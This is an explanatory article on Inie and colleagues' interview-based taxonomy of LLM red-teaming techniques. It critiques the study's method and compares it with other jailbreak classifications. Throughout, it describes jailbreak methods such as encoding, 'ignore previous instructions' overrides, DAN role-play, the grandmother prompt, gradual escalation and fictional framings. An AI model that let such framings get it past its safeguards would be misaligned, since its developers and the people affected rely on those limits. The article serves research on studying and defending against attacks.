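# Nanna Inie's taxonomy of the strategies and techniques used to red-team large language models

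## How the taxonomy was made from 28 interviews

*Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) classifies the ways people try to make large language models misbehave, a practice called red teaming. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers a written request by predicting what comes next; chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on one. The taxonomy is based on interviews with 28 people who red-teamed LLMs for a living or for amusement. It has 5 top-level categories, then 12 strategies (general approaches, such as Roleplaying), then 35 techniques (concrete moves within a strategy, such as Personas). The authors posted a first version as a preprint on 10 November 2023, and the journal PLOS ONE published the final paper on 15 January 2025.

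Nanna Inie is an assistant professor at the IT University of Copenhagen who researches technology meant to support human thinking. Jonathan Stray, a former Associated Press editor, is a senior scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Leon Derczynski works on the security of language models at NVIDIA.

### Jailbreaks, red teams and grounded theory

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives a model. Companies train their models to refuse some prompts, and a jailbreak gets a model to produce what its makers meant it to refuse. The word comes from early iPhone owners, who "jailbroke" their devices to change the background image or install pirated software, which took specialist knowledge. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone who could write a sentence could try to jailbreak a model, and many people posted screenshots of their successes on Twitter and Reddit. According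 to ITU, the study grew out of Derczynski's fascination with how some of these people behaved towards the models.

Red teaming is an older, military term. In a war game, the red team plays the enemy and the blue team defends. The purpose is to improve the defenders' plans. Computer security borrowed the term for exercises in which a team attacks a system, with a stated goal, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. When the interviews began, it was unclear whether the people posting ChatGPT screenshots were doing anything similar, and the researchers did not at first call it red teaming.

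Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a qualitative method that builds a theory from interviews or observations instead of testing a hypothesis set in advance. Researchers start analysing with the first interview and use what they find to guide later ones. They label passages, group the labels, and look for one central phenomenon to which everything else relates: its causes, what people do in response, the circumstances that influence them, and the consequences. In this study, the central phenomenon is attacking language models. The taxonomy covers what people do, which the method calls "strategies", so it is one part of a larger theory that also covers motives, community and consequences.

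### The interviews and the people in them

Inie and Derczynski held the interviews by video call in December 2022 and January 2023. The recordings total 1,603 minutes, an average of a little under an hour per person.

The researchers found participants by purposive sampling, which means choosing people for what they know instead of at random. They first approached the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking. They found others by snowball sampling, in which the interviewer ended each conversation by asking who else might be worth talking to.

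The interview guide, which Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) attached to the preprint, includes questions about what the participant would call the activity, what counts as a success, and what to do when an input fails. The interviewers told participants the general subject at the start but explained the study's aims only in a debriefing at the end. They also changed the guide as they went. After the first interview, they realised that talk about prompts was vague without a prompt to look at, so they made it a priority to ask participants to share a screen and attack a model live while thinking aloud. This was a way to get at tacit knowledge, which skilled people use without being able to describe it. The taxonomy therefore rests partly on what people did in front of the researchers and not only on what they remembered doing, though the researchers do not report how many agreed to a demonstration.

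The 28 interviewees had varied occupations, including penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), distinguished engineer, associate professor, game designer, artist and student. One handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Their employers included Microsoft, Google and Scale AI. Eight reported a PhD as their highest level of education, and two reported high school. Thirteen were in their thirties.

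The group was far less mixed by gender, with 24 men among the 28 interviewees. Inie and her co-authors approached twelve practitioners who were not male, and four agreed to an interview. They attribute the imbalance partly to whom they found through their sampling and partly to who was willing to talk. They suggest that the tinkering character of the activity may also play a role, but leave that question to future research. The taxonomy therefore contains very little of what women were trying on these models that winter.

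### From 265 tags to 35 techniques

The researchers transcribed the recordings with OpenAI's Whisper software, then annotated the transcripts by hand in four rounds. They highlighted passages and attached one or more short tags to each, such as "motivation: curiosity" or "strategy: distraction".

| Round | Interviews | Who annotated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | The two original authors, together |
| B | 10 | Three annotators, each alone on a share of the interviews |
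| C | 2 | All three together, followed by discussion and written descriptions of many of the tags |
| D | 13 | Inie, alone |

The third annotator, who was one of the people interviewed, joined between rounds A and B. The two original authors had already annotated that person's interview, and they invited the interviewee to join because they thought the person's knowledge of "certain societal perspectives" would help the analysis. The journal article does not name the person. In the preprint, however, Inie and colleagues thank Stray among their participants, list only Inie and Derczynski as interviewers, and list all three as annotators, which suggests that the third annotator was Stray. An annotator with first-hand knowledge of red-teaming may notice things that an outsider would miss, but is also less detached, because the annotator's own account is part of the data being interpreted.

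This first pass, called open coding in grounded theory, produced 265 tags on more than 2,000 highlights. Many tags overlapped, and the authors call them "messy", which they intended at that stage. In the next step, axial coding, they sorted the tags into 16 clusters (including motivation, metaphor, community and concerns) and a group of leftovers. In the last step, selective coding, they reviewed the clusters, tags and interviews and decided what the final theory would include.

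The researchers built the taxonomy from 190 interview passages tagged "strategy" and 134 tagged "tool", their catch-all for specific ways of attacking a model. They read through the passages, noting what distinguished each approach and what it shared with others. They compared these observations with their notes from the interviews, listed names for the approaches, and sorted them into techniques and higher-level strategies. Then they reread the passages to check their descriptions against what the interviewees had said, and corrected any that didn't match.

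Some of the vocabulary in the interviews came from the interviewers. Their guide included the question "Imagine you have a toolbox. What tools are in there?", so it is unsurprising that several participants spoke of a toolbox. A few rejected the comparison. One preferred a "pile of powders and potions", because people know what a tool is for but not what a given prompt will do.

Most technique names, such as Strong arm attack, are the participants' own words. The three authors coined the names of the strategies and categories while putting the taxonomy together, and the line between categories such as Possible worlds and Fictionalizing reflects their judgement. All 5 categories and 12 strategies are the same in the 2023 preprint and the 2025 article, but the techniques changed slightly. The authors dropped the preprint's Surprise attack and shortened Latent space distraction to Distraction.

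### What the authors mean by LLM red teaming

Participants had no common name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming, four prompt injection, three gaming, three hacking and two jailbreaking, and some used several of these terms. They also used at least 18 others, including "scrying" and "spellcasting". The authors chose "LLM red teaming" and justify it with five characteristics they found in the interviews.

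The activity is limit-seeking, meaning that people try to find the limits of what a model will do. One participant described it as getting the model to do something its creators did not want. It is also non-malicious ("vanilla" in the preprint) and manual, with a human writing the prompts. It is a loose team effort, because people borrow and vary each other's prompts and are careful about credit. The fifth characteristic is an "alchemist mindset", which means that people mix things together and see what happens, without a settled theory of why a prompt works. Most participants did it for fun, and many mentioned curiosity or concern about the harm that untested models might do. Some also had a job or a reputation to consider.

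Two of the five characteristics, "non-malicious" and "manual", owe much to how the authors limited the study. They sought people who shared their jailbreaks in public, and they concede that anyone with illegal aims was unlikely to admit to them in an interview. They also excluded automated attacks because they were interested in people writing prompts by hand. These limits are reasonable, but they make the two characteristics as much selection criteria as findings. A researcher who uses the taxonomy to label attacks by criminals or by other programs is applying it outside the population it came from.

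The study's definition is not the only one in use, even among those connected to the study. NVIDIA's post about the study, *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, goes through the five characteristics and then gives its own definition, which leaves out alchemy and manual work: systematic testing of AI models, and of systems that contain them, for vulnerabilities and behaviours that pose a risk.

### Why there are no counts, and what follows

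Inie and colleagues mostly choose not to report how many participants were behind a finding. They argue that thoughts and feelings can't be counted in units and added up. In the preprint, they give the example of one participant who is strongly concerned about language models and another who is slightly concerned. It would make no sense to report that one and a half participants were concerned. The researchers also argue that an outlier is as interesting as the average when the purpose is to explore an unknown subject, because even one practitioner doing something a certain way shows that it is a way of doing it.

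The authors use words with fixed ranges instead of exact numbers of participants. "Most" means more than 14 of the 28, "many" or "several" means 7 to 13, "some" means 4 to 6, and "few" means 2 or 3. They use these words for a handful of techniques. For instance, several participants described Distraction, and many described Scenarios. For other techniques, such as the Strong arm attack, the authors quote one participant and don't indicate how many others mentioned it.

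The table presents the 35 techniques as equals, and readers can't tell from the study which were common. Where ranges appear, they count the people who mentioned something in conversation, not how often anyone tried it. The study also has no success rates. Participants sometimes estimated one (a participant said that giving the model examples fixes the output "90% of the time"), but these are impressions from memory, on models that the companies kept changing.

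A success rate measured in January 2023 would soon have been out of date anyway. By the time of publication, the authors write, many of the techniques they had observed no longer worked on the most popular models. Inie told Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, that the wording of a particular attack rarely transfers from one model to another, but the strategy and reasoning behind it usually do. Inie also said that the general theory had held up well in the two years since the interviews. That is plausible, but it is the author's own assessment, and the study covers a single winter, with no later interviews for comparison.

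The researchers justify the small sample by saturation, the point at which further interviews stop adding to the categories or challenging them. They judged that they had reached it at 28 interviews, and they note that fairly few people were openly publishing jailbreaks to begin with. One participant estimated that the whole scene was "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter", trading ideas in group chats, and the researchers found part of their sample by asking its members for names. In a circle like that, later interviews would repeat earlier ones whether or not the supply of possible attacks was running out. The researchers also don't show how many new tags each successive interview produced, so readers can't check for saturation themselves. Saturation is decent evidence that they covered this community at that moment. They claim only that the list is complete for what they documented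 in the interviews, and they state outright that it is not a list of every possible strategy.

The argument from the single unusual case seems stronger, at least for a catalogue. NVIDIA makes the same point about red teaming in general, where one failure shows that the failure is possible. Inie adds, in the interview with Dolan, that measuring is useless until one knows what to measure, so qualitative work has to come first. The authors still want measurements afterwards, and name quantitative refinement and testing of their concepts as future work.

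Neither defence addresses agreement between annotators. Researchers often have two people label the same text separately, then calculate how far their labels match beyond what chance would produce. Inie and colleagues report no such figure, and the procedure they describe could hardly have produced one. One person annotated each of the 23 interviews in rounds B and D, and the annotators worked on the other five together, so there were no separate judgements to compare. To keep their labelling consistent, the three annotators relied on a discussion after round C and the tag descriptions that came out of it. That may well have been enough to produce the taxonomy, but it doesn't show whether two strangers, given the same attempt to make a model misbehave and the same table of 35 techniques, would pick the same technique.

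## The five categories and how to tell them apart

Whether two strangers would pick the same technique depends largely on how clearly the entries differ. This is the full taxonomy as Inie and colleagues published it in 2025, with the techniques of each strategy in alphabetical order:

| Category | Strategy | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code & encode | Base64; iPython; Matrices; ROT13; SQL; Stop sequences; Transformer translatable tokens |
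| Language | Prompt injection | Ignore previous instructions; Stop sequences; Strong arm attack |
| Language | Stylizing | Capitalizing; Formal language; Give examples; Servile language; Synonymous language |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion & manipulation | Distraction; Escalating; Reverse psychology |
| Rhetoric | Socratic questioning | Identity characteristics; Social hierarchies |
| Possible worlds | Emulations | Unreal computing |
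| Possible worlds | World building | Opposite world; Scenarios |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres | Forum posts; Games; Poetry |
| Fictionalizing | Re-storying | Goal hijacking |
| Fictionalizing | Roleplaying | Claim authority; DAN (Do Anything Now); Personas |
| Stratagems | Scattershot | Changing temperature; Clean slate; Regenerate response |
| Stratagems | Meta-prompting | Ask for examples; Perspective-shifting |

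Roughly, the categories differ in what the person changes: the form of the text (Language), the persuasion (Rhetoric), the rules of an imagined setting (Possible worlds), the genre or role (Fictionalizing), or the conditions of the exchange (Stratagems).

### Language

Inie and colleagues compare a change of language, as they use the term, to a person switching from English to Swahili. NVIDIA says language strategies change the surface form of words but not their meaning.

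In Code & encode, a person uses code or an encoding, either in the prompt or in the answer they ask for. One participant mentioned Base64 and ROT13, standard ways of turning readable text into other characters, as a way past restrictions. Another used SQL, a database language, to ask for content in the form of a table. Matrices are grids of numbers that refer to the model's internal dimensions. Transformer translatable tokens exploit the way a model splits text into small units, called tokens, before processing it.

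iPython is an interactive environment for writing and running code. One participant set up a prompt in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was to consult iPython for its answers. They thought this worked because iPython is well documented and its use is clear. Their purpose was to overcome GPT-3's limitations, which is not the same as getting past a refusal, so not every technique in the table is a way to jailbreak a model.

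Prompt injection exploits the fact that many applications join the developer's instructions and the user's text into a single prompt, which lets the user write text that overrides the instructions. One participant called this hole "currently unfixable" because developers had no way to mark part of a prompt as untrusted. The technique Ignore previous instructions covers that command and similar ones that nobody would give to a human. In a Strong arm attack, the person types a command as if they had an administrator's power to switch off the filter. Stop sequences are markers that signal the end of a text, and a model may treat whatever follows one as a new instruction.

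Participants already questioned how long prompt injection would keep working. One had heard that the classic version didn't seem to work on Anthropic's model, and was surprised that it might have lasted less than a year. They expected attacks that exploit real ambiguity about what is appropriate to last longer than commands to ignore instructions.

Stylizing changes the style of a prompt but keeps to ordinary language. It is the only strategy that Inie and colleagues attribute to all participants. A person might write formally or subserviently, reword a request, use capital letters to suggest urgency, or supply examples for the model to continue.

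### Rhetoric

Rhetoric strategies use arguments or pressure that might work on a human. One participant imagined writing for a diligent person with a high-school education who was not allowed to ask questions.

Persuasion & manipulation has three techniques. In Distraction, a person uses an unrelated context or task, such as a translation, to get something past the filter. A participant suggested that the new context makes the model associate the situation with "this other set of priorities", but added, "I don't know if it's right or not". Inie and colleagues included that caveat in the preprint but cut it from the article, and they did not test the explanation.

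In escalating, the red-teamer starts with a small request and asks for slightly more at each turn. One participant wanted a plan for turning the world into paper clips, a well-known thought experiment about an AI that takes a trivial goal to extremes. The participant first asked how to get more paper clips, received ordinary business advice, and kept raising the quantity. The authors connect this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to something small makes a person more likely to agree to something large.

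In this taxonomy, reverse psychology means presenting oneself as someone who is trying to do the right thing. The term usually means asking for the opposite of what one wants, so a labeller should follow the definition and not the name. The name comes from a participant who had presented themselves this way to the model and then wondered aloud, "Maybe it's reverse psychology."

The name "Socratic questioning" can also mislead. Inie and colleagues use it for attempts to expose bias that a model has picked up from its training data. In philosophy, it means a series of questions that leads someone to a conclusion, which sounds more like Escalating. Someone using Inie's strategy acts neutral and somewhat naive, avoids slurs, and refers to groups indirectly. With Identity characteristics, the reference might be a nationality, a religious symbol or a historical event. With Social hierarchies, the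 person might request a story about a criminal and let the model decide who the criminal is.

### Possible worlds and Fictionalizing

Possible worlds and Fictionalizing are the hardest two categories to tell apart, because both involve asking the model to imagine something. The authors distinguish them by whether the person invents new rules or borrows existing material. A person using Possible worlds describes an environment with different ethics or physics, while someone using Fictionalizing draws on existing genres or people, often assuming that the training data included text about them.

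Emulations, one of the two strategies in the Possible worlds category, has the model imitate another system. Its only technique, Unreal computing, has the model act as an imaginary Linux computer. The participant who described this pointed out that an imaginary computer has no restrictions. If one of its tools has a bug, the user tells the model that the bug no longer exists.

World building creates a scene much like the real world, except that certain restrictions don't apply. One participant used Opposite world to ask what the model's "goody two-shoes" character might do there. Scenarios make an unacceptable act seem right or necessary. Examples include a Roman gladiator fight and an emergency in which someone may get hurt unless the model helps. One participant said that many such attempts put the request in a context where it looks innocuous.

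Switching genres, one of the three fictionalizing strategies, means asking for the content as a poem, game or forum post. One participant asked for instructions for raising the dead in the form of a poem and got them.

Re-storying continues an existing narrative but changes its direction. One participant described a prompt in which a character named after the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky screened requests. Attackers continued the story so that the character died. The participant reasoned that, to a language model, the security check was "nothing more than a narrative".

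In Roleplaying, the person takes on a role or gives one to the model. Claim authority means speaking as an expert or someone in charge. DAN is a family of widely shared templates for a character with no restrictions. Personas are other characters, who may have moral codes of their own. One participant preferred to ask what someone who believes a claim would argue, instead of asking for arguments in its favour.

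The test works well for a poem or an imaginary computer. It works less well for DAN, which is meant to be free of the usual rules but which the authors put under Roleplaying. Conversely, the gladiator fight appears under Possible worlds even though it is a historical setting that people have written about at length. These examples suggest that the category depends on whether the changed rules apply to the whole setting or only to one character. A labeller could use that rule, but the authors do not state it. NVIDIA's summary makes the categories even harder to separate by describing Fictionalizing as a shift to "a fictional world or set of conditions", which fits Possible worlds just as well.

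### Stratagems

The fifth category is stratagems, a word for ruses of war. Inie and colleagues use it for "other tactics or meta-tactics", which often depend on knowing how a model works or how models differ. It is partly a category for whatever the other four leave out. The name does little to distinguish it, because they also describe the participants' approaches in general as a skilful use of stratagems.

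Scattershot means trying again under different conditions. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so Regenerate response can produce something new from the same prompt. Changing temperature makes the output more or less random, usually more. Clean slate means starting a new conversation, so earlier messages no longer influence the answer. One participant complained that once a model had put werewolves in a story, the only remedy was to undo everything back to before they appeared.

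Another participant said that some people regenerate a response 100 times, get 12 toxic answers and conclude that the model is 12% toxic. But the figure describes only that one prompt, which the person may have chosen because it had already produced something toxic.

In Meta-prompting, the person uses the model to help plan the attack. In "Perspective-shifting", they ask what the model would say if it lacked a restriction. The authors never define "Ask for examples" by name. The closest they come is describing a participant who had the model compare its answer with the desired one, then asked what request would have produced the desired answer. In "Give examples", which falls under Stylizing, the person supplies the examples instead.

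### What changed between the preprint and the article

The table in the 2023 preprint has 36 entries. The extra one is Surprise attack, which Inie and colleagues describe as the opposite of Escalating: the person uses prepared text to make the application comply immediately. They don't explain in the article why they removed it. They may have done so because the description covers how quickly an attack works but not what it consists of. The preprint's abstract also changed, and the version of 10 December 2024 gives the number of techniques as 35, so anyone citing the preprint should say which version they used.

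The preprint called Distraction "Latent space distraction". Latent space is a model's internal, numerical representation of text, so the old name implied that the distraction takes place there, an implication the shorter name avoids. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy Reference Tool*, a website that reuses the taxonomy, still uses the old name.

The authors also changed their reason for placing prompt injection under Language. In the preprint, they explained that an attacker has to adjust the text to the particular model and prompt, and added that almost any "derailing" prompt could theoretically count as prompt injection. In the article, they dropped that remark and explained instead that prompt injection makes use of "trusted input" from the system's backend.

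The new definition is better for deciding what counts as prompt injection, because it requires a developer's instructions for the attacker to override. But it seems a weaker reason than the old one for putting prompt injection under Language, because the source of the trusted text has little to do with the form of the attacker's language.

### Borderline cases

The technique Stop sequences appears under both Code & encode and Prompt injection, so the 35 entries contain only 34 distinct names. Inie and her co-authors explain that it can be used as part of a prompt injection. Both strategies belong to Language, so a labeller can be sure of the category but not the strategy. A sensible rule would be to label it Prompt injection when new instructions follow the stop marker and Code & encode when the marker only halts the model. The one participant quoted on the technique describes using it with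 new instructions.

Goal hijacking has a different meaning in other studies. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied two attacks on GPT-3: goal hijacking, which they defined as replacing a prompt's original goal with the goal of printing a target phrase, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker gets the model to reveal its hidden instructions. A later survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), likewise treats these as the two forms of prompt injection. Inie and colleagues know of this usage but put Goal hijacking under Re-storying, because their participants described redirecting a whole narrative. Counts of "goal hijacking" from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

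The authors also argue that the injection version, unlike the narrative version, requires some technical knowledge of code or databases. This is doubtful, because Perez and Ribeiro found that even "low-aptitude" attackers could easily misalign GPT-3 with simple handwritten inputs.

In another case, a person asks the model to act as a deceased grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about her factory job. This looks like Roleplaying, since the model takes on a persona, and the bedtime story suggests Switching genres. But the authors give it as an example of Distraction, apparently because they think the role draws the model away from what it is being asked to reveal. The example is missing from the preprint, and the article links it to an online discussion instead of giving a participant's number, so it may not come from the interviews.

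Two of the taxonomy's examples come from the same participant and describe nearly the same habit. In the quotation for Formal language, which is under Language, the participant describes writing the way a professor would write to a student, without spelling mistakes. In the quotation for Claim authority, which is under Fictionalizing, the participant describes addressing the model like a professor setting an assignment, as opposed to writing in lower case with misspellings. A labeller who saw only the resulting prompt would have trouble telling which technique it used.

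The authors explain Language with the example of writing a prompt in another human language, Swahili, but none of the 35 techniques consists of doing this. Asking for a translation doesn't count, because they treat it as Distraction.

Socratic questioning differs from the other categories because it is defined by its aim. A person could look for bias through a poem, a persona or an encoded message. One participant separated the subject from the approach, describing a spreadsheet with attributes such as race, gender and age on one axis and 10 or 20 adversarial approaches on the other, to see which combinations made the model fail. The taxonomy instead lists references to those attributes as techniques, alongside the approaches this participant would combine them with.

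Scattershot involves no change of wording, so someone who reads only the prompt can't detect it. They would need to know that the user had pressed a button, changed a setting or opened a new conversation.

The categories therefore don't follow a single principle. Base64 is defined by the form of the text, Distraction by its supposed effect on the model, Socratic questioning by the person's aim, and Scattershot by what happens outside the text. A single attempt can have all of these features. An encoded poem that tests for bias would fit Language, Fictionalizing and Rhetoric equally well.

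The overlaps cause trouble mainly when a researcher needs exactly one label per attempt. NVIDIA notes that one input may draw on several techniques, and the taxonomy's own example of prompt injection combines Stop sequences with Ignore previous instructions.

Inie and colleagues present the taxonomy as "a starting point for conceptualizing and categorizing" attacks, and say that an exhaustive one would be impossible to fit into a paper. That is a fair explanation for why the taxonomy has no place for the Swahili prompt, since anyone can add a technique. It doesn't help classify the grandmother prompt, which already fits in at least three places.

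## How it compares with other classifications of jailbreaks

Other researchers have classified jailbreaks differently. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and found that no two categorize the ways of writing an attack identically. Comparing what the researchers collected and how they sorted it helps in choosing among them. Finished prompts show the wording of an attack but not how its writer arrived at it, and a classification by wording can separate two attacks that a classification by purpose would group together.

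### Catalogues from 2023 and 2024

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) classified 78 prompts from one website, Jailbreak Chat. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts separately, starting from eight patterns listed in the online guide Learn Prompting, then compared results and settled on ten patterns of three types. Pretending changes the setting but keeps the question, for example by having the model play a character. Attention shifting also changes the task, for example from answering a question to continuing a story. Privilege escalation is an attempt to remove the model's restrictions outright. A prompt could belong to more than one type, and 97% involved pretending, 18% privilege escalation and 6% attention shifting.

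These shares describe what people saved on one site in early 2023. Liu and colleagues defined a jailbreak prompt as a general template that a user can combine with any question, so an approach such as Escalating, which takes several messages, could hardly appear in their data. Unlike the interviews, their study measured how often prompts succeeded. They sent 31,200 queries to two OpenAI models and found that privilege-escalation prompts that combined several techniques were more likely to succeed.

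Rao, Naik and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, sort techniques by the level of language they exploit:

- orthographic: script and encoding
- lexical: particular words or strings
- morpho-syntactic: sentence structure, such as an unfinished sentence for the model to complete
- semantic: the meaning of an instruction or example
- pragmatic: context, persuasion and role play

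Rao and colleagues classify the attacker's intent separately from the technique, because one technique can serve several intents. This avoids a problem in Inie and colleagues' taxonomy, which lists Socratic questioning among the approaches even though it is defined partly by its aim of finding bias. Rao and colleagues argue that their five levels cover every attack by someone without access to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. That is plausible but not very informative, since any text has spelling, words, structure and meaning. The pragmatic level alone includes persuasion, DAN and other role play, which Inie and colleagues divide between two categories.

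Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked why safety training fails. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) summarises their answer as two kinds of failure. With competing objectives, a prompt sets one of the model's goals, such as following instructions, against its safety goals. With mismatched generalisation, a request differs so much from the examples in safety training that the training doesn't carry over, as can happen with encoded text. These categories explain why a jailbreak works, and someone who has only the prompt may not be able to tell which one applies.

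Schulhoff and colleagues (2023) collected about 600,000 prompts through HackAPrompt, a worldwide contest, and listed 29 techniques. Inie and colleagues point out that contestants almost always had to make the model print a specific phrase, and wonder whether this requirement influenced the contestants' strategies. The requirement may help explain why the list has no class for social engineering, which Damianakis and Psounis note.

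Zeng and colleagues (2024) drew on social science to list 40 persuasion techniques, while Inie's taxonomy has three under Persuasion & manipulation. They used the list to build an automatic jailbreaking tool that outperformed algorithm-focused methods. Their list is more useful than Inie's taxonomy for studying persuasion, but it is of little use for studying other kinds of jailbreak.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected jailbreak prompts from Jailbreak Chat, FlowGPT, GitHub, Reddit and Discord, leaving out those that forum users had voted down. They also ran a study in which 92 people, including novices, tried to jailbreak models. People without specialist training could jailbreak the models, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. The researchers sorted the participants' attempts into eight approaches, including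 Role Play and Disguised Intent. In three of them, the participant used the model itself as a co-designer, prompt engineer or proxy.

### Newer classifications

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in general. According to Damianakis and Psounis, its 2025 edition sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and capability. This helps an organisation work out what an attacker could damage and with what access, but it is less useful for comparing two prompts that have the same objective and need the same access.

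Giarrusso and colleagues developed their taxonomy using a structured red-teaming challenge, in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. The nine tasks included drawing out gender bias and getting the model to reveal a hidden word. The researchers assembled seven families of techniques from earlier classifications, refined them with what they saw in the challenge, and labelled all 1,364 conversations, most of them in Italian. The students succeeded in 185 conversations, or 13.6%.

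| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation & fictional scenarios | Assigns a role or invents a setting | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal-conflicting | Gives goals that compete with the safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model or overcomplicates the task | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters or pressures | 250 | 14.4% |
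| Data poisoning | Supplies misleading examples or premises, or escalates gradually | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding & obfuscation | Disguises the text | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access | 100 | 11.0% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 6.4% |

The success rates don't show which families are most effective, because most conversations have several labels, so a success may count towards several families at once. Students also chose their own techniques, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. One task, which involved getting round an arbitrary restriction, had a success rate of 48%. The term "data poisoning" usually refers to tampering with a model's training data, but here it refers only to the conversation.

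Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether the taxonomy helps a model detect jailbreaks. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks. It recognised 65.9% as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. All 91 were jailbreaks, so the test couldn't measure whether the taxonomy also led to more false alarms.

Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks only by construction, their term for how an attacker builds the text, regardless of what it requests or how it reaches the model. Their classification has six classes and 34 techniques, and allows several labels per attack. By their definitions, Regenerate response is a way of searching for an attack and exposing bias is a goal, so neither belongs in the classification. Sorting only by construction avoids the mixing of principles in the interview-based taxonomy, but leaves out things that red-teamers do. The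 classification also covers only prompt injection, so it excludes attacks on a model's own safety training when there are no developer or user instructions to override.

### How the categories match

The table below matches the 12 strategies to three other classifications by comparing their published definitions. Many matches are partial, and "none" means the classification has no comparable technique.

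| Inie and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Rao and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language:** Code & encode | Program execution | Orthographic techniques | Encoding & obfuscation |
| **Language:** Prompt injection | Sudo mode | Direct instruction | Context ignoring; Sudo/admin mode |
| **Language:** Stylizing | None | Few-shot hacking (Give examples) | Semantic rewriting; Typographical authority simulation (Capitalizing) |
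| **Rhetoric:** Persuasion & manipulation | Translation (Distraction) | Instruction repetition | Persuasion; Distractor instructions; Incremental poisoning (Escalating) |
| **Rhetoric:** Socratic questioning | None | None; bias falls under intent | None; bias is a task |
| **Possible worlds:** Emulations | Program execution | Cognitive hacking | Privilege escalation |
| **Possible worlds:** World building | Research experiment | Cognitive hacking | Benign context framing; Fictional framing |
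| **Fictionalizing:** Switching genres | None | None of its own | Fictional framing; Game scenario |
| **Fictionalizing:** Re-storying | Text continuation | Text completion as instruction | Instruction masking |
| **Fictionalizing:** Roleplaying | Character role play | Cognitive hacking | Role play; Authority-based persuasion (Claim authority) |
| **Stratagems:** Scattershot | None | None | None |
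| **Stratagems:** Meta-prompting | None | None | None |
| *No counterpart among the 12* | Logical reasoning | Machine-generated trigger strings | Refusal suppression; Context saturation; Token splitting; Low-resource languages |

The two Stratagems rows are empty because the search for an attack leaves little trace in the attack's text. Some of the gaps in the last row exist because Inie and colleagues excluded automated attacks, the source of most machine-generated strings. But refusal suppression, which means telling the model not to refuse, is a real omission for anyone labelling prompts by hand.

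These classifications put poetry in different categories. Inie's interview-based taxonomy puts it under Switching genres. Rao and colleagues, who sorted the techniques that Wei's team had tested, list poems under both the orthographic and the pragmatic level. Damianakis and Psounis treat poetry as obfuscation, because it rewords the request.

Different schemes also use the same name for different things. Inie and colleagues classify goal hijacking as a technique, Rao and colleagues classify it as an intent, and Giarrusso and colleagues treat it as another name for their whole goal-conflicting family. Converting labels from one scheme to another therefore requires comparing their definitions.

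### Manipulation or mechanism

In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (2026), Zhou, Sun and Meng object that existing taxonomies sort jailbreaks by how people carry them out and not by the weaknesses that make them work. Without knowing the weaknesses, they argue, defenders can only react to attacks they have already seen. They use the schemes of Liu and Schulhoff as examples, but the objection applies equally to Inie's 35 techniques.

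Zhou and colleagues instead classify 43 jailbreak methods from 36 papers by four weaknesses in the model. Two come from training, where the model has seen too little data of some kind or has learned patterns of human behaviour that an attacker can exploit. The other two arise while the model answers. Extra text can draw its attention away from the harmful part of a request, and the model tends to continue from existing text without reconsidering it. They link each weakness to defences, such as safety training in more languages for the first and checks during generation for the last.

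For someone building a defence, the objection is fair. An encoded request and a request in a rare language may exploit the same gap in training and need a similar remedy, but the taxonomy's 35 techniques include only the first.

Inie and colleagues wanted to record what people do and think when they attack a model, often without knowing why a prompt works. Interviews can't establish what happens inside a model, so a taxonomy of mechanisms based on them would have been guesswork. However, the table only partly serves the study's aim, because it lists manipulations and leaves the thinking behind them to the quotations. A reader who uses the table alone gets little of what makes the study different.

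Sorting by mechanism also takes judgement. Zhou and colleagues labelled each of the 43 methods by comparing it with their definitions of weaknesses, and they assigned more than one weakness to most of them. Researchers also disagree on what a mechanism is. Giarrusso and colleagues call their families "mechanism-oriented", although these include impersonation, which is something an attacker does. For Damianakis and Psounis, a mechanism is the part of the text that an attacker changes to influence one of the model's decisions, and they describe this as a simplified account of the model's behaviour.

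A researcher can record both the technique, as an observation, and the mechanism, as a hypothesis about why the technique works. They should go in separate columns, because the same technique might exploit different weaknesses in different models.

### Do later taxonomies confirm the findings?

Inie and colleagues write that subsequent taxonomies "only confirm and support" their early findings. As examples, they match Rao's orthographic techniques to Language in their own taxonomy, Zeng's persuasive prompts to Persuasion & manipulation, and Yu's Role Play to Roleplaying.

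The second and third pairings are reasonable. The first fits Base64 and ROT13 but not the rest of Language. Rao and colleagues put misleading examples and commands to ignore instructions under semantics, and pleading under pragmatics. The two schemes therefore contain many of the same attacks but group them differently, and grouping is what distinguishes a taxonomy from a list. The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with "only", since it contains techniques that didn't come from the interviews.

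The word "subsequent" also needs qualifying. The interviews ended in January 2023, before any of these catalogues appeared, but the papers by Liu's and Rao's teams came out in May 2023, six months before the preprint of the interview study. Inie and her colleagues could have read both before settling on their categories.

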